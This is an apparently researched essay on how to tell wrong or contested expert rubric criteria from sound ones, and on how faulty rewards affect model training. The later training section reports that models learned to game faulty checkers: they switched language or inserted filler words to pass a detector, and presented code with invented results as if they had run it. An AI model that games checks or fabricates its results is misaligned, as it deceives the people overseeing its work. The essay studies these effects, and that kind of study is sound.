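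In the same project, two experts graded answers to 101 tasks, and their verdicts agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.589). Kappa corrects for chance agreement and the 93.9% figure does not, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, experts approved almost all the criteria but often disagreed about how to apply them.

One of the finance rubrics could produce the opposite pattern. The user asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum in a crisis without forced asset sales. A criterion worth 10 points requires the answer to name four steps, one of which is "portfolio rotation/asset sales". Graders would easily agree that an answer with only the other three steps fails the criterion, but bankers might well disagree about whether even planned sales belong in the answer.

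If the 6.1% rejection rate holds for the whole collection, reviewers would object to about 1,200 criteria. Some of these may not be contested, because a reviewer could mark "disagree" for a false, irrelevant or badly worded criterion. The count also excludes contested criteria where the reviewer happens to share the author's opinion. If a profession is evenly divided over a criterion, a randomly chosen reviewer will approve it half the time.

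### Asking for reasons

Experts' written reasons may be more useful than their marks for judging whether a criterion is contested. Researchers who study labelled language data have a similar problem, because annotators often label the same sentence differently. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank chose "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right.

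Human label variation is a broader category than contested criteria, because experts can give different answers without disagreeing. For example, one doctor might suggest amlodipine and another a diuretic for the same patient, with each happy with the other's choice.

How much of the disagreement comes from error depends heavily on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. But preferences are mostly a matter of taste and priorities, while many rubric criteria make factual claims.

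Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate error from legitimate variation. Their annotators read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 500 pairs came from a collection already known for disagreement. In the first round, four annotators chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgements.

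The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still endorsed their own explanation for it, which was true of 129 of the 878 distinct labels. Annotators no longer endorsed 221 of their explanations, but legitimate variation remained, with the average number of labels per pair falling only from 1.76 to 1.50. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators rejected some of their own explanations, and to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that most peers accepted. Some increase was expected, since the procedure removes labels that people reject.

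An apparent split among annotators can come from a simple mistake, as one pair of sentences shows. The first sentence says that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction". One of them also chose "implies", giving an unrelated explanation about a speaker who doesn't understand something. In the second round, all four rejected that explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. Counting the labels would give a four-to-one split even though there was no real dispute.

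In a harder case, an annotator compared the statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the explanation, but two of the three other annotators accepted it. An author's change of mind is therefore good evidence of an error, but not proof. Authors can also stick to their first judgment when they shouldn't. When an explanation for "neither" failed at least one of the two checks, it was usually because the other annotators rejected it and its author did not.

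Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well other people's votes identify the labels that annotators withdrew. They ranked the labels from least to most popular, treating the least popular as the most likely errors, and scored each ranking by average precision. A random order would score about 15%. The first-round votes of the four trained annotators scored higher than the votes of 100 crowd workers (40.8% against 32.5%), and the annotators' second-round judgements of each other's explanations scored a little higher still (46.5%).

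This procedure could work for rubrics. The specialist who wrote a criterion would give a reason for it, other specialists would add reasons for or against it, and everyone would judge the anonymous reasons some weeks later. But the annotators in the study were mostly master's students working on a task that needs no outside facts. A doctor who misremembers a maximum dose will probably still endorse the mistake a month later, so rubric reviewers would need sources as well as reasons before the second round. Even then, as Xu, Santosh and Plank note, explanations put a disagreement in context but don't fully settle whether it is an error.

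### One answer key or several?

Anthropologists face a related problem when they study an unfamiliar culture, because they know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among informants. Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed competence, *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to any question. It also assumes that people guess when they don't know the answer.

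On a yes-or-no question, two people give matching answers if both know the answer, or if at least one guesses and the answers happen to coincide. It follows that

share of matching answers = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) ÷ 2

and therefore

*D*₁*D*₂ = 2 × (share of matching answers) − 1

Three or more people form enough pairs to estimate each person's competence without knowing the right answers. Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores.

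The same calculation can test whether there is only one key. In an invented example, four specialists each judge whether 40 criteria are acceptable. A and B belong to one school of thought, C and D to another. Each pair from the same school agrees on 36 criteria, or 90%, which the formula converts to 0.8. Each pair from different schools agrees on 28, or 70%, which the formula converts to 0.4.

| | A | B | C | D |
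|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

(The diagonal is each specialist's competence multiplied by itself, which is also 0.8 here.)

If everyone shared one key, differences in competence alone would explain the whole table. Statisticians check this with the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each independent factor explains. The largest eigenvalue here is 2.4, the sum of any row. The second is 0.8, the sum of a specialist's entries for their own school minus the sum for the other school (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4).

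According to *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), the usual rule is to accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. This panel's ratio is exactly 3, so it just passes, even though the two schools' keys differ on 10 of the 40 criteria. If they differed on only four, the ratio would be 9, so a panel can pass easily and still be divided over several criteria.

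Groups can also fail the test when a question has only one right answer. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, two of the three groups that answered questions about US state capitals had ratios below 3 (2.76 and 2.62). Dermatologists who judged skin lesions had ratios of 10.26 and 6.73. Those high ratios suggest that the dermatologists shared a standard, but that standard could still have been wrong.

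Failing the test for a single shared answer key doesn't prove that there are rival schools. Romney and colleagues applied the method to people in a Guatemalan town who had classified 27 diseases. The first factor explained 69% of the variance in answers about whether a disease is contagious, and the second explained 8%, as expected with one shared key. For answers about whether a disease needs a "hot" or "cold" remedy, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%. The researchers suspected two cultures and reanalysed 12 people who seemed to belong together, but found no common key. The townspeople had no coherent shared system for hot and cold remedies. Specialists could produce the same pattern if the criteria were too vague to judge.

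Later versions of the theory, including the model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), allow for several answer keys. But *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes the theory's use in machine learning as still limited. The theory requires the same few people to judge many of the same criteria, which most rubric projects don't arrange. It is also better for describing a panel than for judging one item, and Romney and colleagues advise against trusting its answer to any particular question too much. A developer could use it to find out whether reviewers form groups with different views, and then read the criteria on which those groups differ.

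### When most of the panel is wrong

Experts can all agree on a criterion that is wrong. Suppose five Florida lawyers review an outdated criterion that gives a client injured in 2024 four years to sue. None of them has noticed that the limit is now two years, so all five approve it, although anyone who looks up the statute can see the mistake. If all five relied on the same outdated handbook, their agreement is little better as evidence than one lawyer's opinion.

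McCoy (2018) explains in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* that larger groups make majority votes more reliable only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and adding more reviewers lowers that chance further.

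*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule for finding the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

In the standard example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Most say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. In McCoy's illustration, 60% say yes, while the average prediction is that 80% will. "No," the correct answer, therefore gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 20%. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because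 the two groups were about equally confident.

McCoy also gives a medical example. Doctors may prefer to err on the side of caution with a possible tumour, so that 90% of them call a malignant tumour malignant and 65% call a benign one malignant. A 65% majority for "malignant" is then evidence that the tumour is benign.

The rule could also work for the Florida criterion with a larger panel. Suppose that 13 of 20 lawyers believe the deadline is four years and predict on average that 90% of the panel will agree. The other seven know about the change and predict on average that 70% will miss it. The average prediction for "four years" is (13 × 90 + 7 × 70) ÷ 20 = 83%, but only 65% choose it. The rule therefore selects two years, which is correct. If all 20 had missed the change and expected everyone to agree with them, the votes would match the predictions and the rule would fail.

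MIT reports that the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, in tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. The mathematical guarantee is stronger than the experiments alone would justify, but it assumes that people reason consistently and know roughly how others would vote if each answer were true.

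The rule also assumes that there is a right answer. In a dispute over graded exercise therapy, it would still choose a side, and the choice might depend on which side had misjudged its own popularity. For rubrics, the predictions may be more useful than the rule's answer. Specialists in a well-known controversy can usually predict that their colleagues will disagree. If a minority objects to a criterion and almost everyone is surprised, the objectors may know something that the others don't, and a reviewer should check their sources before calling the criterion contested.

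### What a split is worth

A criterion is more likely to be contested if experts split over it, but how much more likely depends on how often they also split over sound or wrong ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 criteria, of which 900 are sound, 40 wrong and 60 contested. Suppose also that experts split over 15% of the sound ones because of misreadings and vague wording, 40% of the wrong ones and 80% of the contested ones. That gives 135 + 16 + 48 = 199 splits, of which 48, or 24%, involve a contested criterion. These figures are invented, but the problem will arise whenever most criteria are sound and experts sometimes make mistakes.

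If the reviewers then exchanged reasons and sources, and this settled 120 of the splits over sound criteria and 12 of those over wrong ones, 67 splits would remain, 48 of them (72%) over contested criteria. A disagreement that remains after such an exchange is therefore much better evidence that a criterion is contested than a split in the first vote, even one that meets the RAND/UCLA method's definition of disagreement.

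A criterion is more likely to be contested if the same specialists take the same side on related criteria, if they divide according to their training, and if each side can state the other's argument fairly. If different specialists dissent from one criterion to the next, or dissenters change their minds when asked again, carelessness or unclear wording is a better explanation for the disagreement.

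A criterion is more likely to be wrong when the objections point to the same checkable fact, such as the patient's country or the date of a law, and especially when its author concedes after seeing that fact. One objector who has the current statute should count for more than a dozen colleagues who approve from memory. Unanimous approval makes a criterion less likely to be wrong or contested, but the effect is smaller if the reviewers trained in the same place or used the same handbook. Unanimous rejection makes the criterion very likely wrong, provided the reviewers have seen the author's reasons and the facts of the task.

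## Does a strong model's failure on a criterion show that the criterion is wrong?

Specialists' time is expensive, so a developer may want to use a strong model to find the criteria that need review. If a model usually gives good advice but loses points on one criterion, that criterion may be wrong. The strength of this inference depends mainly on how often the model fails sound criteria.

Suppose a collection has 950 sound criteria and 50 wrong ones, and a model fails 90% of the wrong ones because good advice tends to violate them. The table compares three models.

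| Share of sound criteria the model meets | Wrong criteria it fails | Sound criteria it fails | Chance that a failed criterion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 73% | 45 | 256.5 | 15% |
| 60% | 45 | 380 | 11% |

Before the test, the odds that a given criterion is wrong are 1 to 19. A failure by the strongest model multiplies those odds by 18 (90% ÷ 5%), which raises the probability that the criterion is wrong to about 49%. A failure by the weakest multiplies them by only 2.25 (90% ÷ 40%). The small model that Mehta and colleagues trained failed about 27% of the criteria on unseen expert-written tasks, so for many rubrics 15% may be a more realistic probability than 49%.

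The 49% figure also depends on the other two assumptions. It falls to 27% if only 2% of criteria are wrong, roughly the rate in JHealthBench-L. It instead falls to 24% if the model fails only 30% of wrong criteria, which could happen if it shares the rubric writers' mistakes or has trained on similar rubrics.

Contested criteria make it even harder to tell from a failure alone whether a criterion is wrong. If 60 of the 950 other criteria are contested and the strongest model fails half of them because its answers reflect the opposing view, it fails 45 wrong criteria, 30 contested ones and about 45 sound ones.

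A strong model's failure is also weaker evidence of an error in a rubric than in the answer key to an exam with one correct answer per question. A physics answer that differs from the key contradicts it, but a response can fail a criterion just by not mentioning the subject. For example, a reply that leaves out fluid resuscitation doesn't imply that the patient can do without fluids. A developer looking for wrong criteria should start with answers that contradict a criterion, such as those that give 119 where the rubric requires 911.

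### Regrading the physics benchmarks

Some of the best evidence for the inference comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), most of them at Yale, wanted to know why leading models scored poorly on six physics benchmarks when physicists found them very capable in practice. For four benchmarks, the researchers reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on two of these benchmarks and one on the other two.

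Three of the four benchmarks drew on existing exercises and exams. The reviewers attributed 148 of the 152 failures on these to the benchmark or its grader, and four to the model. Of the 148, 57 were faults in the question or the reference solution. The other 91 were grading errors, nearly all by programs that rejected correct answers written in a different form. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. Including the four model errors, 95 of the 152 failures did not come from a faulty question or reference solution.

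The fourth benchmark, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is closer to an expert-written rubric. Specialists wrote its very difficult questions to test AI models. GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt on 98 of the 202 text-only physics questions. The reviewers blamed the question or reference solution for 86 of these failures, the grader for four and the model for eight. In one case, the question's author had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic slip at the end and gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. The category of 86 also covers ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, so the reference answer was not necessarily wrong in every case.

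On this benchmark, 88% of the model's failures were on faulty questions, a far higher share than in the calculation above, mainly because at least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were faulty. The model failed 12 of the 116 questions that the reviewers kept, about 10%. If it took a test in which only 5% of questions were faulty, failed 90% of those, and failed sound questions at the same rate as here, only 31% of its failures would be on faulty questions.

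The review method had weaknesses too. The reviewers were doctoral students in physics, who saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI model. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed about 56 of them (29%). A third review settled those disagreements. On Humanity's Last Exam, 13 of the 24 disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. The preliminary review could have pushed both reviewers towards the same conclusion, so their agreement on the other 140 cases is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

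Ansari and colleagues used a better procedure for the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. Specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and Ansari and colleagues asked them to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. Only one specialist reviewed each question. The specialists found faults in 30 of 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 on CritPt, so the high rate of faults on Humanity's Last Exam is plausible.

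After the review, which removed 86 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, the model's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%. Removing those questions alone could have raised the average to as much as 82%, so the increase does not independently confirm the reviewers' judgements.

Repeated failure does not prove that a question is faulty either. One question kept after the review required adding three numbers. In all four new attempts, the model correctly found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals. A model can make the same mistake every time, so four failures may be little more informative than one.

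### When the experts found their own mistakes

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, because the people who wrote the answers rechecked them. It contains 50 problems from theoretical physicists, with unpublished solutions. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five models tested, at first scored in the high eighties in percent, according to coauthor Suvrat Raju, quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the researchers then gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The experts rechecked their calculations and corrected subtle errors, and in each of these cases Astra's answer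 was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, which suggests that about five of the original answers were wrong.

A weaker model's failures may be less worth investigating than Astra's. GLM 5.3, the weakest model in the main test, solved only 21 of the 50 problems. The five problems with faulty answers could account for at most about a sixth of its failures, compared with about five-sixths of Astra's.

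Even Astra's objections were sometimes mistaken. In a separate test without web access, it rejected two problems as impossible, although both had solutions. The experts' corrections also came from investigating the models' apparent mistakes, so an error that Astra shared with an expert could have gone unnoticed. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

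Andreas Karch, a physicist who had supplied one of the wrong answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day. He told Kagan-Kans that it has comments on nearly all of them. Astra is therefore useful for finding things to check, but we can't tell from the number of comments how many are right.

### What carries over to medicine and law

A physicist who doubts a model's objection can redo the calculation, and some medical answers can be checked the same way. To audit MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each patient's score without seeing the benchmark's answer, and generally kept a result only if at least four copies agreed. Physicians worked through 50 of the disputed cases and agreed with the model in 37 (74%), far more often than with the benchmark, but they did not agree with the model in the other 13.

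Sometimes a calculation has more than one defensible result. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to the equivalent dose of morphine. Under older US guidance, 80 mg of methadone a day counts as 960 mg of morphine (80 × 12), while the current factor of 4.7 gives 376 mg. Ye and colleagues note that some states' guidance still seems to follow the older schedule. Other questions in the benchmark describe an illness over several weeks without specifying whether to score the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge.

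Physics questions can have similar gaps. One CritPt question didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four, and a physicist fixed it by stating the convention. Adding a missing date or scoring time can often fix a medical question too, but no added detail will settle the dispute over statins for healthy 80-year-olds.

In such cases, whether a model's objection is upheld may depend on who reviews it. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests AI systems that help choose cancer treatments from a tumour's genetic profile. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of its cases. One agreed with all 50 reference labels and the other with only 34. Most of the differences were about whether the case contained enough information or whether a better treatment was available, and they may partly reflect how strictly each oncologist applied the definitions. If a model had objected to all 50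 labels, the first oncologist would presumably have rejected every objection, while the second might have upheld 16.

Evidence from law is less encouraging than the physics results. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that specialists had reviewed. On the ten hardest questions, at most one model chose the reference answer. If failure by strong models reliably showed that a reference answer was wrong, most of these ten answers should have been wrong.

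The researchers classified only one of the ten as a flawed question, because an answer option reads "thirty percent (10%)". They attributed another failure to a contested doctrine about when criminal law begins to protect life, and called a third question ambiguous. Two questions required a government resolution that the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for them. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. The physics reviewers might have counted the missing resolution as a fault in the question, so the number of flawed questions depends on how a flaw is defined. But nearly all the models failed these questions, and in most cases probably not because the lawyers had got the law wrong.

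The models in this study had no internet access. A model that can search would probably do better on the recent ruling, and its remaining failures would be better evidence about whether the criterion is wrong. The same applies to medical criteria that depend on current guidelines.

### What makes an objection good evidence

A strong model's failure on a criterion is weak evidence that the criterion is wrong, because the failure alone doesn't explain why the answer and the criterion disagree. To get an explanation, a developer can show the model the criterion and ask it to find the mistake, either in its own answer or in the criterion. An objection to the criterion is good evidence if somebody can verify it without relying on the model's reputation.

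Objections that rest on a source are the easiest to verify. If a model objects that an injured client in Florida no longer has four years to sue, a reviewer can settle the matter in minutes by reading the 2023 statute. But the reviewer does have to open the source, because the citation may be wrong. Manrique and colleagues used a judge model, which they had checked against human experts, and found that only about half of the legal provisions cited in a sample of the Colombian models' written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A genuine source may also be irrelevant to the task. For example, the guideline that recommends more diuretic for heart failure doesn't apply to the woman whose swelling came from diltiazem.

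A model's objection can also rest on a calculation, such as a dose based on a child's weight or a filing deadline counted from a date. The reviewer should do the calculation before reading the model's version. In Ye and colleagues' study, a physician who read the model's criticisms of seven labels agreed with all seven. The physicians' mostly blind review of the 50 disputed cases is much better evidence, because the model's reasoning could not influence them.

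Many objections to rubric criteria can't be checked in either way. For example, a model might object that a criterion gives too little weight to the risk of falls in a frail patient. The best available evidence for such an objection is that it persuades a specialist who doesn't know where it came from. Reviewers who know that a famous model made the objection may defer to it, or dismiss it if they distrust AI.

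Fluent writing can still sway reviewers who don't know whether an argument came from the criterion's author or the model. Among the 15 models in the Colombian study, those whose answers seemed to address the question most directly tended to be less accurate (rank correlation of −0.46). A developer can reduce this influence by presenting the author's reasons and the model's objection in the same format and at similar length. The developer can also include some false objections to criteria known to be sound, to measure how often reviewers accept a bad argument.

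To see why that rate matters, suppose the strongest model in the first table objects to every criterion it fails. About 45 of its objections are correct and 48 are mistaken. If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, 11% of the criteria they reject are sound. If fluent arguments persuade them to uphold half of the mistaken objections, that figure rises to 37%.

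A good objection doesn't prove that a criterion is wrong, because the criterion's author may have an equally good reply, which would make the criterion contested. The physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study had no such reply, and they corrected their answers. An author's concession is weaker evidence that the criterion was wrong if the author was just deferring to the model.

Models can also search for faults without answering the questions first, but they still raise false alarms. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked models whether multiple-choice questions broke any of 19 rules of good question writing. GPT-5 agreed moderately with human reviewers on questions from AI benchmarks (kappa = 0.50) and less on exams written by educators (0.30). Faults were so rare on those exams that a program that never reported one would have matched the human labels 93% of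 the time, while GPT-5 matched them 87% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the rules cover how a question is written, not whether its answer is true. Still, when most criteria are sound, a checker must raise very few false alarms to be worth a specialist's time.

### Why agreement among models adds little

Waiting until several strong models fail the same criterion before doubting it would work well if the models made mistakes independently. Suppose three models each fail 90% of the 50 wrong criteria and 5% of the 950 sound ones. If their failures are independent, all three will fail about 36 of the wrong criteria and almost none of the sound ones, so a criterion that all three fail is more than 99% likely to be wrong.

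If the models have similar weaknesses, a shared failure is much weaker evidence that the criterion is wrong. Suppose that when one model fails a sound criterion, the other two both fail it 60% of the time, and that all three fail together on 85% of the wrong criteria. All three then fail 42.5 wrong criteria and 28.5 sound ones, so a criterion they all fail has only a 60% chance of being wrong. That is just 11 percentage points higher than with one model.

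These percentages are invented, but models do share many errors. When models in the Colombian study got the same question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in much larger collections of models, with more accurate models making more similar errors. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

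Similar training data is one likely cause of errors that models share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. All four agreed on a wrong answer to six questions, and the researchers traced four of these mistakes to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. The same models were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. Shared errors could be more common in medicine and law than in mathematics, because much of what a model learns in those fields is convention.

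Models may also all fail a question because the question is faulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models all missed the same six of 46 GPQA questions, and lists flawed questions, shared biases and misconceptions as possible explanations. The models' agreement does not show which explanation is right, so someone still has to examine each question.

Even if models made their errors independently, their answers could show only which side of a contested criterion they tend to support, not that the other side's reasons are bad. None of the 15 models chose the reference answer to the Colombian question about when criminal law begins to protect life. This result is a good reason to ask the lawyers who approved the answer to explain it, but it does not show that they are wrong.

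Models may also agree simply because they have all learned the majority view. If developers had trained a hundred models on the medical literature of the mid-1980s, nearly all of them would probably have rejected the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and their agreement would have added no evidence beyond the opinion of the doctors who wrote that literature. If even one model had cited Marshall and Warren's published evidence, a reviewer could have checked it.

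## What does a wrong criterion do in training, and how should it be handled?

A developer may have used a wrong criterion in thousands of updates by the time specialists confirm the error. The damage depends on which answers the criterion favoured, how often the policy produced them, and how much the other criteria still distinguished between rollouts. Most experiments on faulty rewards are in mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare a faulty reward with a correct one. The results apply only partly to rubrics written by doctors.

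### Random and systematic errors

A false positive rewards a bad answer, and a false negative withholds reward from a good one. Both kinds of error can be random or systematic. If errors are random, every bad answer has the same chance of being rewarded, and every good answer has the same chance of being rejected. A systematic error depends on a recognizable feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

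Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. Suppose a checker rewards 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. A good answer then earns the reward 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The difference, 0.7, is a quantity called *J*:

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If *J* is above zero, the theory predicts that the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give bad answers. Experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs showed the same threshold. In practice, noise can still lower the final score even when *J* is above zero. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at *J* = 0.3 the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8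 for clean rewards.

A wrong criterion is a systematic error because it applies the same mistaken test to every rollout. Depending on its wording, it can produce false negatives, false positives or both. The criterion that gives 6 points for amlodipine produces false negatives, because it withholds those points from equally good answers that suggest a diuretic. A criterion for the Osaka user that gave 5 points for naming any emergency number would produce false positives, because it would credit 911 as well as 119. The criterion that requires 911 produces both, because it rewards the wrong number and penalizes the right one. On its own, it has false positive and false negative rates of 100%, so its *J* is −1.

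Rad and colleagues' theory covers random errors in a whole reward, so it can't predict the effect of one bad criterion among a dozen. It does show why a criterion that requires a mistake is worse than a noisy one. In the closest experiment with rubrics, reported in *Checking the Checkers*, negating entire rubrics lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage.

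### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Without the added errors, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

In separate runs, the researchers made the checker flip rewards at random, reject correct answers in a common format, accept almost correct answers, or accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Moderate random errors mostly just delayed learning. Rejecting a format also delayed learning, because the model first had to stop using that format. In an extreme version of format rejection, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated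 words.

The false positives did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with clean training, but stalled at 64.3% when the checker rewarded any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The outcomes differed because each word came with a different kind of answer. When the model opened with "Certainly!", it still mostly worked through the sum correctly. Answers containing "python" tended to present some code and then an invented result, as if the model had run it.

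Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, training plateaued. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

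The criterion that requires responses to name 911 in Osaka resembles the "python" trigger. Half the rollouts in the earlier example name 911, and a correct criterion would give them an advantage of −1. A criterion that rewards a harmless but unnecessary reminder is more like "Certainly".

The comparison has limits, and Egashira and colleagues list rubric rewards among the settings that still need testing. In their experiment, the trigger word earned the whole reward, whereas naming 911 earns only 5 of 15 points. Recommending the adrenaline injection therefore still raises the reward, and a general collapse is unlikely. However, their mild results for false negatives may be too optimistic for rubrics. A model could avoid the format error by writing the same correct answer differently, but it can meet a criterion that requires a mistake only by making that mistake.

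The damage also depends on how many tasks share the fault. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a rubric based on a literal reading of "improve my Spanish", which rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. They argue that training on such a rubric teaches the model to follow the wording of a request over its context. One such rubric may have little effect, but the same misreading in hundreds of rubrics could give the model a general habit.

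### The dispute over noisy rewards

Some researchers have concluded that training can still work when many of the rewards are wrong. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Their model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on supposedly incorrect answers and came within 5% of the accuracy they got with correct ones.

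Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked Shao and colleagues' incorrect answers and found that 8 of the first 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the software had failed to match two forms of the same answer. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and trained a model on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers. Its accuracy on the same standard test was 9% lower than with correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With half the training answers wrong, none of five improved training algorithms recovered the lost accuracy.

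The two sides partly studied different errors. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, any wrong answer to those questions earned the reward, so the policy had no particular mistake to learn. The other 60% still rewarded correct answers. Each of Zhu and Kang's wrong labels rewarded one specific mistake that a model of the same kind had produced, so the policy could easily repeat it, and it earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones.

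A wrong label can reinforce a mistake only if the policy sometimes makes that mistake. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" when this happens. If no rollout matches the label, it is "inactive". Every rollout then fails, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Inactive labels can still lower performance. Their model averaged 44.5 on six mathematics tests when a tenth of the labels were inactive and wrong, and 36.1 when half were.

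An inactive criterion does less harm in a rubric, because the other criteria still distinguish the rollouts. For example, the Brazilian emergency-number criterion would be inactive in a group of rollouts like the 54 answers in the Japanese chest-pain case, none of which met it. It would become active if even one rollout gave the Brazilian numbers.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing suspect labels automatically. They used the policy's most common answer to a question as the new label if that answer became steadily more common and stayed the same over time. This raised average scores on the mathematics tests by 3.6 to 3.9 points. The same method would be risky for rubrics, because once most rollouts name 911, the policy's most common answer is the mistake.

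The effect of an error depends on the model and the subject as well as the type of error. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, an active error. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once half the labels were wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. On mathematics, Llama fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones.

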